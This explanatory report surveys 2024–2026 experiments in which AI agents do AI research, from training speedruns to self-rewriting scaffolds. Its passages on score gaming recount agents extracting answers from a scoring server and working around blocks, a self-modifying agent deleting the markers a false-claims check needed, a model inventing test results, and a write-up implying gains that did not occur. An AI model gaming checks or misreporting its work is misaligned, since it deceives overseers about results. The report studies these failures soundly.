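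A 52-fold speedup leaves less than 2% of the original running time, so by Amdahl's law the agent must have sped up or eliminated nearly everything the program did. This is possible only if the starting code was slow throughout, which Gemini's training code was not. The test also runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips, according to Prime Intellect. The result therefore doesn't show that Claude could make Anthropic's real training runs 52 times faster. Still, the rise from 3 to 52 on the same task in eleven months is better evidence of progress than either number alone.

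The comparison with people shows only what a person can do in a working day, and someone with a month might get well beyond 4 times. Longer time limits favored people in *RE-Bench*, an earlier comparison by Wijk, Lin and colleagues on seven AI research tasks. The best agents, running on 2024 models, scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high.

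Newer agents make better use of long runs. In Prime Intellect's August test, Fable 5's best run had cut training to 3,010 steps after a day and took more than a week to cut it to 2,726. Anthropic calls Claude superhuman at optimising steps within a clearly defined experiment, which is a fair description for a contest lasting a day.

### Why these tasks suit agents

An agent can make progress even if most of its attempts fail, as long as each attempt is quick. Only about 3% of the changes in Karpathy's run helped, but each test took five minutes, so a single chip can run almost 300 a day. If each test took a week, running 700 in a row would take more than 13 years.

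In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten agents share a record of results while working on a small language model that had to fit into 16 megabytes and train in ten minutes. The agents completed about 18 trials an hour, compared with two for a single agent. Across this task and two others, they ran 1,197 trials without anyone choosing or repairing experiments, and 45 of those trials set a new best score.

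The shared record helped because agents could learn from earlier failures. In 200 trials on the 16-megabyte model, agents improved the score by 0.73% when they could read earlier results and by 0.33% when they could not. The shared record also helped in another task, training a 12-layer nanochat model within a fixed time. One agent found and replaced a slow version of attention in the code. Later agents used the time saved to train on more data, and the model's CORE score eventually rose from 0.162 to 0.224.

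The scores are also hard to dispute. A program computes the loss on a fixed text as a single number, and the agents in these experiments could not edit that program. Nobody has to judge whether a result is interesting or a paper is well argued, which was necessary in the open-ended projects that MASS used. The scores are still noisy, which is why Prime Intellect required eight runs, but an agent can measure the noise and allow for it. An agent can also undo a failed change quickly by restoring the old file.

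The same features mean that speedruns could also be used to train agents. In *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026) suggests rewarding a model whenever it beats the previous record, which is reinforcement learning using the scoring that the speedrun already provides.

Trials that take little compute stop helping when the agent runs out of different things to try. Naihin and Fallah trained a model with 14 billion weights to propose changes in the autoresearch setup and rewarded it for novelty. After 100 training steps, only about 10% of its proposals were still new. A stronger model would probably take longer to run out of new proposals, but it would face the same problem.

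### From small models to large ones

A company wants recipes that train large models quickly, but the experiments take little compute only because they use small models. A recipe can be faster than another on a small model and slower on a large one for several reasons.

The best settings change with model size. Larger models usually need smaller updates, so a learning rate that is ideal for a small model may make a large one unstable. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) distinguishes this problem from a harder one, in which the available options differ between small and large models. Its small models had 22 to 24 layers and its large ones had 34 to 36, so the best small design wasn't an option for the large models.

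A short time limit also rewards changes that can be wrong for longer training. Naihin and Fallah found that the dominant strategy in five-minute runs was to shrink the model so that it could complete more updates. This works in five minutes, but over weeks of training a larger model has time to overtake the smaller one, and a search based on short runs will have rejected it. *AutoScientists* (2026), which used the same five-minute task, warns that the resulting model is undertrained and that its score should not be taken as a measure of language ability.

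Large training runs also have different bottlenecks. Thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, and a change that saves arithmetic on one machine might not reduce the time spent waiting for other machines. METR adds that the largest models often have a different architecture from the speedrun's, so the parts worth improving may differ.

Some changes do transfer to larger models. Karpathy's 20 changes worked when he doubled the number of layers, which can more than double the number of weights. In *AutoData* (2026), which also uses nanochat, a 12-layer model has 286 million weights and a 24-layer one has 1.38 billion, nearly five times as many. Fixes for mistakes such as the missing scaling factor are good candidates for transfer, since the mistake presumably hurts at any size. But a model with 100 billion weights would be about 70 times larger than the 24-layer one, and success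 over a fivefold range is limited evidence that changes would transfer that far.

The best example of a method carrying over from small models to much larger ones is Muon, an optimiser that a person invented for the speedrun in 2024. It was later used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models. METR connects this to research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the biggest gains in training efficiency come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. Such an innovation can look modest in a small test, where a trick that exploits a quirk of small models can look better even if it is worthless at larger scale. Picking whatever wins at small scale is therefore a poor way to find methods that help large models.

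AlphaEvolve avoided the problem by testing its rule on the matrix shapes and chips that Google uses. That works for a routine that can be timed in a fraction of a second, but not for an optimiser, whose value shows only after a long training run. Prime Intellect isn't strongly convinced that the methods from its speedruns would scale. The same difficulty affects research with other goals. For example, an alignment method developed by Anthropic's agents did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

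A safeguard that needs less compute is to test each change at several model sizes and see whether the gain shrinks as the model grows. The nanochat project accepts a new record only if the change is principled enough to work across model depths, and *AutoData* tests its method for choosing training data at five sizes. If a gain holds steady or grows at every size tested, it is reasonable to expect it in a larger model. But each additional size takes more compute to test, and the largest runs take too much to repeat for every promising idea.

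## Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researchers

The alignment method that failed to transfer to production-scale models came from an experiment published in April 2026. Alignment research aims to make models behave as their developers intend. In the experiment, Anthropic gave agents the open research problem of how to train a strong model well when its only teacher is a weaker one. An agent working on its own underlying model also lacks a stronger teacher.

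### Learning from a weaker teacher

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced this version of the problem at OpenAI. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a model far more capable than any person wrote a million lines of complicated code, nobody could rate it reliably. No such model was available for experiments, so Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the people and a large one in place of the superhuman model.

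The small model first learns a task from correct answers. It then labels new examples, making some mistakes, and the large model trains on those labels. The large model might learn to copy the mistakes. But it might outperform the small model, because pretraining has already given it much of the knowledge it needs, and the labels only have to bring that knowledge out.

Burns and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered:

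gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak model's accuracy, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. Suppose the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%. If the strong model reaches 65% after training on the weak model's labels, it has recovered 5 of the 20 points, for a score of 0.25. The score is 0 if the strong model only matches the weak model, and negative if it does worse.

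In the OpenAI experiments, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when training also encouraged it to be confident in its own answers. The results were much worse for reward models.

### The agents and the human baseline

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used the half-billion-weight Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak teacher and the pretrained 4-billion-weight Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong student. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so they were not improving their own underlying model. They had to get the student to predict which of two chat answers people prefer, much like the reward models that OpenAI had trouble with. The team held back two other tasks, checking mathematical solutions and checking computer programs, to see whether the agents' methods would also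 work on those.

Nine agents worked in parallel, each in an isolated workspace. They shared a forum for findings and a store of code, and a server returned a score whenever an agent submitted predictions. Each agent started with a vague suggestion, such as using tools that examine a model's internal activity or giving some training examples more weight. The agents then proposed hypotheses, ran experiments, read each other's results and decided what to try next. Each training run took less than two hours.

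After five days, 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, the best method had recovered 97% of the gap. Two of the human researchers had previously spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23%.

This comparison favours the agents in several ways. The two researchers tuned four methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also started with working code for the researchers' baselines and spent far longer on the task. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would work 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The costs may have been closer. In a follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Anthropic paid human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, 112 hours would cost $16,800, excluding computing.

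The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, so their best score partly reflects luck, though luck probably doesn't explain much of a 74-point difference. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, fairly call the experiment a "bounded human comparison". The agents greatly improved on a week's tuning of known methods, but the experiment didn't test what new methods two experts could develop in 800 hours.

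### How the methods worked

Several of the agents' methods use what the strong model already knows to work out which of the weak model's labels to trust. One method, which recovered 78% of the gap, does this with probabilities. Suppose the untrained strong model thinks there is a 70% chance that people prefer answer A, while the weak model says B and is right 60% of the time on examples like this. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is correct is

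(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61

The method therefore trains the strong model on a label that leans towards A instead of the teacher's label. The trained model gives better estimates than the untrained one, so the method uses them to correct the labels again, then repeats the process once more.

Another method recovered 93%. It first searches the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that reverses when the two answers swap places, as a judgment of which answer is better would. Training then relies mostly on examples where this pattern agrees with the weak label. Next, the method makes small random changes to the trained weights and moves towards those that make the model more confident and consistent. A consistent model that gives answer A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first also gives it 80% when A comes second. This test needs no labels. The method does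 all this from 16 random starting points and combines the results.

Combining 16 models usually improves accuracy, whatever the quality of the labels. If the ceiling comes from a single model trained on correct answers, as seems likely, some of the 93% may come from combining models rather than from better use of the weak labels. Measuring the ceiling with 16 combined models as well would show how much.

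Other methods were simpler. One recovered 68% by training first on the half of the examples where the weak model was most confident, then on all of them with smaller updates. Another recovered 75% by keeping only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted how the strong model groups similar texts. Wen and colleagues call this method "alien", but say that most of the ideas were simple and intuitive, and took far less time to check than they would have taken to invent. Many came from directions the researchers had expected to fail.

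### What helped the agents search

The different starting points seemed to help a lot. A second team of nine agents without them soon converged on a few ideas, mainly training the student on its own predictions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), that team still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers had.

The follow-up casts some doubt on the value of human guidance. Chen and colleagues gave 30 agent runs an idea from an experienced researcher and let 30 others choose their own, and the two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas also didn't help. The follow-up used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and different problems, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But the April result comes from only one team in each condition.

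In early trials, Wen and colleagues found that a fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing made the agents perform worse. An agent with an untested hypothesis would run a full experiment because that was the next step, while an agent without a workflow would run a small test first. They also argue against evolutionary search, the approach AlphaEvolve uses, because it selects ideas mainly by their scores. If training fails because the updates are too large, the idea gets a low score even if it is sound. An agent that reads the training log can find the fault, fix the setting and try again.

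### How the agents gamed the score

The agents found several ways to raise the score without learning from the weak teacher. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it had the student choose that answer. This bypassed the weak teacher and the problem the agents were meant to solve. On the programming task, agents wrote and ran tests to see which programs worked. They also identified which programs came from the same language model and which models tended to write correct ones.

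Some agents used the scoring server to extract the correct answers. If an agent changes one prediction from A to B, leaves the rest alone and sees the score rise, B must be right. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about. Other agents trained the same model from many random starting points, picked the version that scored highest and used it to train the next.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the offending entries. The researchers had used chat preferences for the main experiment because that task was harder to game.

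For each task, the researchers included test examples from a different source or of a different difficulty, but these did not expose all of the shortcuts. On mathematics and programming, methods that exploited patterns in the data also worked on those examples because they contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

### New tasks and a production model

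They tried two of the methods from the chat task on mathematics and programming, adjusting only the settings. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming, about twice the human baseline for programming. These results are good evidence that the agents had found more than a quirk of the chat data. The other method recovered 75% in mathematics but left the student worse than its teacher in programming. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much worse for programs.

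The researchers also tried the Bayes' rule method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

Wen and colleagues trace the failure to the strong model's initial probabilities, which were too close to 50% to correct many labels. In the example above, suppose the strong model gave A a 52% chance instead of 70%. The chance that A is correct would then be only 42%, and the weak model's label would stand. Wen and colleagues suspect that their prompt didn't draw out all of Sonnet 4's relevant knowledge. They had asked it for an immediate choice between A and B, and letting it reason first might have produced probabilities further from 50%.

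The production trial doesn't rule out that the agents' methods can work on large models. Anthropic says it tried the most effective method, but according to the full report, that method had recovered 78%, and the report mentions no production trial of the method that recovered 97%. The programming and production results still support the researchers' broader explanation that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

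### What people still had to do

The agents designed every experiment themselves, which goes well beyond tuning a recipe someone else wrote. To turn a broad question about supervising smarter models into a single number, people chose the two models, built the datasets and removed patterns that would give away the answers. They also had to notice when a high score came from cheating. Anthropic's later account understates this work by saying that setting the direction was the only meaningful human role.

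Anthropic suggests that agents may make up for poor research judgment by trying very many ideas. That is plausible when each idea gets a score within hours, as it did here, but much less so for research with no single number to optimise.

Calculating the gap recovered also requires the correct answers, which nobody would have for a model whose work people cannot judge. Anthropic hopes that methods found on tasks with known answers could train agents to judge less clear-cut work, such as planning a research project. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that when people's judgments of a task are systematically wrong, nobody can measure directly whether a method has carried over to it. Developers have to predict whether it will. In Anthropic's experiment, the methods carried over unevenly even between tasks with known answers.

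### Ten alignment failures

In the August follow-up, Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and following malicious instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, and each method could train the small model for about half an hour on one chip. As before, the score was the share of the gap a method closed, here the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour. The score combined three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on one benchmark and none on another scored zero.

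This setup closed several of the loopholes from April. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they couldn't extract answers by changing one prediction at a time. A separate Claude model read the code before each run and rejected methods that used benchmark data or text written by a stronger model. The agents never learned which benchmark would be the final test.

For all ten behaviours, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Most of the methods trained the target model on its own outputs, so the agents produced these gains without a stronger teacher.

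The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 safety researchers on all seven behaviours the researchers had worked on, taking an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers had at most eight hours to write up an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

Cheating became less common or at least less successful. The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, and none of the 39 was among the final methods. In 26 of the 39 cases, the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. The monitors could have missed better-hidden cheating.

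In the experiment closest to a model training its successor, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This version had received some initial alignment training, but not most of Anthropic's usual process. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. It tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours, scoring each with Petri, a tool that simulates situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The best dataset had only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

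Sonnet 5 searched directly on the large model, so its solution did not have to transfer from a small one. The 65% is probably somewhat inflated, because Sonnet 5 chose its data using the same kind of audit that produced the final score. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a production model may still need.

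## Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

In Anthropic's experiments, people built the scaffolds and the agents changed only the models they were training. Other agents rewrite their own scaffolds and leave the model's weights unchanged. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) explains the appeal of having one agent do both the tasks and the rewriting. If the agent becomes a better programmer, it may also write better changes to its own code, with gains "hopefully compounding".

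### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues built, starts with one simple coding agent. Its scaffold is a folder of Python code with two tools. One runs commands, and the other views files or overwrites them whole. Each round has four steps:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written like a feature request to a programmer.
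3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes that change in a copy of its own code.
4. The program tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to a weight:

*w* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

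Here *a* is the share of tasks the agent solved, and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. A childless agent that solved half its tasks has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of one that solved 20%. Once the first agent has nine such children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two agents are about equally likely to be chosen. The search favours agents with high scores but keeps returning to those with few children. In the main experiment, the best agent's ancestors included two that had scored lower than their own parents.

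### What the gains depended on

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, and 80 on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. On SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, it rose from 14% to 38%, but on the full Polyglot benchmark it rose only from 14.2% to 30.7%. The full benchmark gives the better estimate because the best agent was selected by its score on the 50 tasks.

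The changes were sensible engineering. One new editing tool replaced an exact piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file. Later versions also tried a task several times and had a model pick the best attempt.

The researchers then removed parts of the method:

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot, 50 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full method | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| No archive: always modify the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |
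| Always modify the best agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |

Without the archive, almost all of the gain disappeared, because one bad change handicapped everything after it. When the starting agent, rather than its improved descendants, wrote every change, the system still achieved nearly two-thirds of the gain on SWE-bench. Most of the improvement therefore came from trying many changes and testing them. Self-improvement accounts for at most the remaining 11 points, and even those are uncertain. The versions ran for the same number of rounds, but the full run cost about $22,000, while the runs without the archive or without self-improvement cost about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full method three times on Polyglot, with consistent results, but give only one figure for each reduced version.

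An outside group that reran the method with newer models also found improvements, but they were less than half as large as the original gains. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 40% to 53.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and from 20.3% to 27.1% on Polyglot. The newer models left less room for improvement on SWE-bench, and the rerun allowed only 800 task attempts, probably far fewer than the original.

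### A version that defeated its check

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes claimed to have run tests that it hadn't, and made up the results. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for a scaffold that would prevent this. The score depended on markers that the scaffold wrote into the record whenever the agent really used a tool.

One version earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the check needed to detect false claims, although its instructions said to leave the markers alone. The underlying problem remained. Another version scored 1.67 out of 2 legitimately, for instance by deleting claims about tools that had not run.

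The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible. But hiding the code wasn't enough, because the check relied on a record that the agent's own scaffold produced. An agent that can rewrite its scaffold can change what it records, so a safer check would use a record that the agent can't alter.

### AIDE² and its hidden tests

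The Darwin Gödel Machine improves coding agents, while AIDE², which Weco announced in July 2026, improves an agent that does AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) describes two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent running on Gemini 3 Flash receives working code and a score to improve. It drafts solutions, fixes bugs and refines the best solution until it has spent a fixed amount of money. In the outer loop, a second agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 rewrites the inner agent's code and tests whether the new version does better research.

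The inner agent sees one score while it works. When it finishes, a separate program scores its chosen solution on hidden data, and the agent's grade is the average of these hidden-data scores over all the tasks. The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if this grade beats the best so far. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that ran successfully had beaten the current best on the visible score, so a loop without hidden data might have accepted them.

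The main run lasted eight days without human intervention. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, seven of which together raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The seven gains averaged only about 0.011, and Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.007 as noise, so one or two of the gains may have been luck. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

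The winning agent switches between five styles of solution, such as cautious or aggressive, instead of always refining the current best. It also works from a short summary of earlier attempts, whereas the starting agent reread all of them at every step. On two of the benchmarks below, this made the typical prompt about 50 times shorter, which left more of the budget for further attempts. Other additions had no effect, including a rule for avoiding lucky high scores that never changed which solution the agent picked.

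Because the outer loop selected on the hidden grade, that grade could itself have become inflated. Srikanth and colleagues therefore compared the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the run:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | After the run | Weco's human-engineered agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
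| FML-Bench (machine learning research, % improvement) | 15.0 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecasting skill) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The improvement over the starting agent is convincing on the first three benchmarks. The evidence of improvement over Weco's human-engineered agent is weaker. The difference is within the noise on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. It is large on ALE-Bench, but Weco's agent did no better there than the simple starting agent, so it was a weak baseline. The weather result comes from one task with three attempts per agent. Still, matching two years of engineering in eight days is impressive, even though the run started from one human-designed agent and used another to do the rewriting.

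The new agent also produced fewer false gains on a different task, writing low-level code for AI chips. Srikanth and colleagues counted a case as reward hacking if the code was faster in an isolated test but lost more than half of that speedup, or crashed, inside a real training program. The rate fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-engineered agent. There were only 38 cases, so the new agent's lead over the human-engineered one is about three cases. This definition also includes code that an agent expected to work. The new scaffold includes a notice in every coding prompt that hidden data will determine the model's score, which may account for some of the change.

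One rewrite fixed a hidden scoring program that failed a whole task whenever a single test case crashed. This repair was legitimate, unlike what happened with the false-claims check. But it means the agent's code could affect how the hidden scorer ran, and some of the rise in the grade may come from the repair.

All five authors work at Weco, which sells this technology, and no one seems to have published an independent rerun. Other groups created the external benchmarks, which makes the results somewhat more credible, but Weco ran the agents on them.

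### Better scaffolds with other models

A rewritten scaffold that suited only one model would stop being useful when the next model came out. Zhang and colleagues tested their best SWE-bench scaffold on two other models without changing it further. Compared with the starting scaffold, it raised the score from 19% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23% to 33% with o3-mini. The best Polyglot scaffold, which was developed for o3-mini, hardly transferred, adding just over one point with either Claude model.

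The gains from AIDE² were also uneven. On ALE-Bench, the new scaffold helped all three models that Weco tried. With a budget of $20 per attempt, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the new scaffold, higher than the 1796 that Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, scored in the old one. On MLE-Bench the gains were smaller, and for Fable 5 the difference was within the noise.

A scaffold probably transfers to other models when it fixes a problem that many models share. Overwriting a whole file to change one line handicaps any model. With the larger budget, 48 of the old scaffold's ALE-Bench attempts ended early because the text had grown too long for the model to read, and a better model doesn't remove that limit. A scaffold that makes up for one model's weakness helps less with models that don't share it.

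### Is the improved agent better at improving agents?

In AIDE²'s main run, Weco's human-engineered agent did all the rewriting, so the run did not test whether the improved agent was better at rewriting agents. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted version becomes the code that the next round edits. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that this broad use of the term is now common for software agents. But in the notation of Liu and colleagues, the run changed *X* but not *I*, so the loop was not closed.

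Weco tested the question separately in what it calls an ignition test. The improved agent from halfway through the run and the human-engineered agent each took the outer role for three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same inner agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-engineered one. The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, while the human-engineered agent took about 40, but the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

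The choice of opponent also limits what the test can show. A tie could mean that the improved agent had become a much better improver and had caught up with Weco's best, or that Claude Opus 4.7 would do about equally well in the outer role with any scaffold. Testing the original starting agent in the outer role as well would distinguish between these explanations.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, improved agents write the next changes, although o1 always suggests what to change. When improved agents wrote the changes, 51% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 33% when the starting agent wrote every change. This is direct evidence that the improved agents had become better at modifying agents without breaking them. It is less clear whether they chose or designed better changes.

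Zhang and colleagues assume that a higher coding score means a better improver, since rewriting an agent is itself a coding task. Wang and colleagues checked this by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. In their rerun of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was only 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be a perfect match. They built a system that chooses parents by the results of their whole family, which predicted later success much better. Its best agent solved 56.7% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, a difference of two tasks out of 60. (Its search did use less than half the computing time.)

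The clearest evidence that agents can get better at making improvements comes from *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does tasks and another that can rewrite the whole program, including itself. To measure skill at making improvements, the researchers froze the rewriting part and let it produce up to 50 new agents for an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They then recorded how far the best new agent outperformed the starting one.

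The original rewriting part produced no gain in the typical run, and neither did agents that a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine had improved on other tasks. Hyperagents that had practised reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots produced large gains, and nearly all of the benefit came from the rewriting part. These hyperagents had learned general habits, such as keeping a memory of past attempts and tracking performance. However, the agent they started from scored zero because it didn't give grades in the required format, as with the untrained models in PostTrainBench. Some of the gain may therefore come from skill at fixing formats. *Hyperagents* states that its results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

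A convincing test would have the original and the improved agent each try to improve the same third agent, using the same underlying model and the same budget. It would repeat this enough times to rule out luck, and compare the resulting agents on benchmarks that neither improver had used. Showing acceleration would also require the better improver to produce a still better one, and so on for several generations. Weco's test followed much of this design, but the company says a conclusive version would be prohibitively expensive.

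### The ceiling set by a frozen model

A better scaffold can't supply a solution that the model can't come up with, a limit Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their system. Changing the model can raise scores as much as many rounds of rewriting the scaffold. Wang and colleagues began their rerun with the Darwin Gödel Machine's simple starting agent, and newer models alone had already raised its SWE-bench score from about 20% to 40%. This also makes the highest recent scores hard to interpret. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later self-rewriting system that solved 78.3% of the 60 tasks, but it ran on a newer Qwen model, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

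Improvement also slows or stops once an agent has learned everything its fixed benchmark can measure, as *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) points out. The paper proposes evaluators that change along with the agents. This could keep the search going, but it wouldn't give a frozen model abilities it lacks.

The main counter-argument is that the model need not stay frozen. A better research scaffold could help an agent produce better training data or find a better training recipe, and so train a more capable next model. There is some evidence for both steps. Yu and colleagues' checklist scaffold improved agents' results on PostTrainBench, and Gao and colleagues made a model much better at training other models by fine-tuning it on records of successful training sessions. AIDE²'s gains on MLE-Bench also suggest that a scaffold rewritten by an agent can be better at training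 models, though the models in those contests are mostly small and specialised.

Neither the Darwin Gödel Machine nor AIDE² has trained its own underlying model. A fairly simple first step could be to give AIDE²'s starting and final agents the same chips and the same open model to train, then compare the models they produce. If the final agent's model were better, it could replace the old model in both scaffolds for another round. This would show whether the improved scaffold also helps the agent train a better model, and whether that advantage lasts once the underlying model has improved.

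## Tests of whether agents can invent new methods

An agent that kept improving its own underlying model would eventually run out of published methods to borrow. The experiments so far are weak evidence on whether agents can invent new methods, because in nearly all of them the agent had to raise a score and could use any technique it knew. In the second half of 2026, several groups tested invention more directly.

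### How often agents change the way a model learns

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded what agents change when they may change anything except the final test. The researchers chose ten research codebases, each with a different kind of algorithm, such as training reward models or pruning (removing weights from a finished model). The agent had four hours on one Nvidia B300 chip to rewrite the code, and could try its ideas on a quick stand-in for the final test. The researchers then ran its code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model.

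Scores run from 0, for a model that has learned nothing about the task, to 1, for a perfect result, and the original code scores 0.1. The 290 attempts averaged 0.166, and 124 of them did worse than the original code. Claude Opus 5, the best of six models, averaged 0.250. These averages understate the agents' performance because a score of 1 was impossible on some tasks. On the pruning task, for example, it would require a language model to predict every word of the test text with complete certainty.

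Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 left the learning procedure alone and adjusted things like training time, settings or how checkpoints were saved. The other 122 changed how the model learns or what it learns from, for instance by rewriting the loss that training minimizes. These 122 averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Raising the models' reasoning effort increased the share of this second kind of submission from 8% to 64%.

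The higher average may not come from rewriting the algorithm, since a model that reasons for longer probably makes fewer mistakes of every kind. The 122 also include any agent that swaps in an alternative loss from a published paper or changes the training data, so the true number of inventions is probably much smaller. Chi and colleagues also cite an analysis of Karpathy's autoresearch setup in which the agent's edits amounted to a search over settings and did worse than two standard search algorithms that use no language model.

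### Rediscovering a method from January 2026

To test whether an agent can invent a method, an experimenter needs one that works and that the agent can't have read about. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, built a test called InnovationEval around a paper that appeared too late to be in the models' training data. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the results.

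The method in the paper was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). It addresses a weakness of GRPO, which gives each answer a single reward. If a model gets 19 lines of a solution right and line 20 wrong, GRPO makes all 20 lines less likely. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) explains that GRPO applies the same correction to every token in an answer, while SDPO corrects each token separately.

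SDPO finds the slip by using the model as its own teacher. After the model has answered, the software shows it some feedback, such as a correct solution, and calculates how probable the model now finds each token of its original answer. Training then moves the model without the feedback towards the model with it. In the form that *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) gives, the correction for a token is

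correction = log(probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

Suppose the model wrote that 7 × 8 = 54. It gave "54" a probability of 0.5 without feedback, and gives it 0.05 when shown the correct solution. The correction is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, so training makes that token much less likely. A token with a probability of 0.9 both times gets a correction of zero. The method needs no larger model as a teacher, so it would suit an agent working on its own underlying model, but it needs useful feedback and a model that can interpret it.

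Epoch asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one, and compared their gains with SDPO's. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, 300 times what an agent gets for one task in PostTrainBench, and no internet access.

Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, and Sol seems to have done this by copying methods it already knew. The method also made training much slower. A faster method can complete more steps in the same time, so the fair comparison is at equal running time. Compared that way, and without the gains that Epoch ruled outside the task, Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all, although its write-up implied that it had.

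### The best of ten reruns

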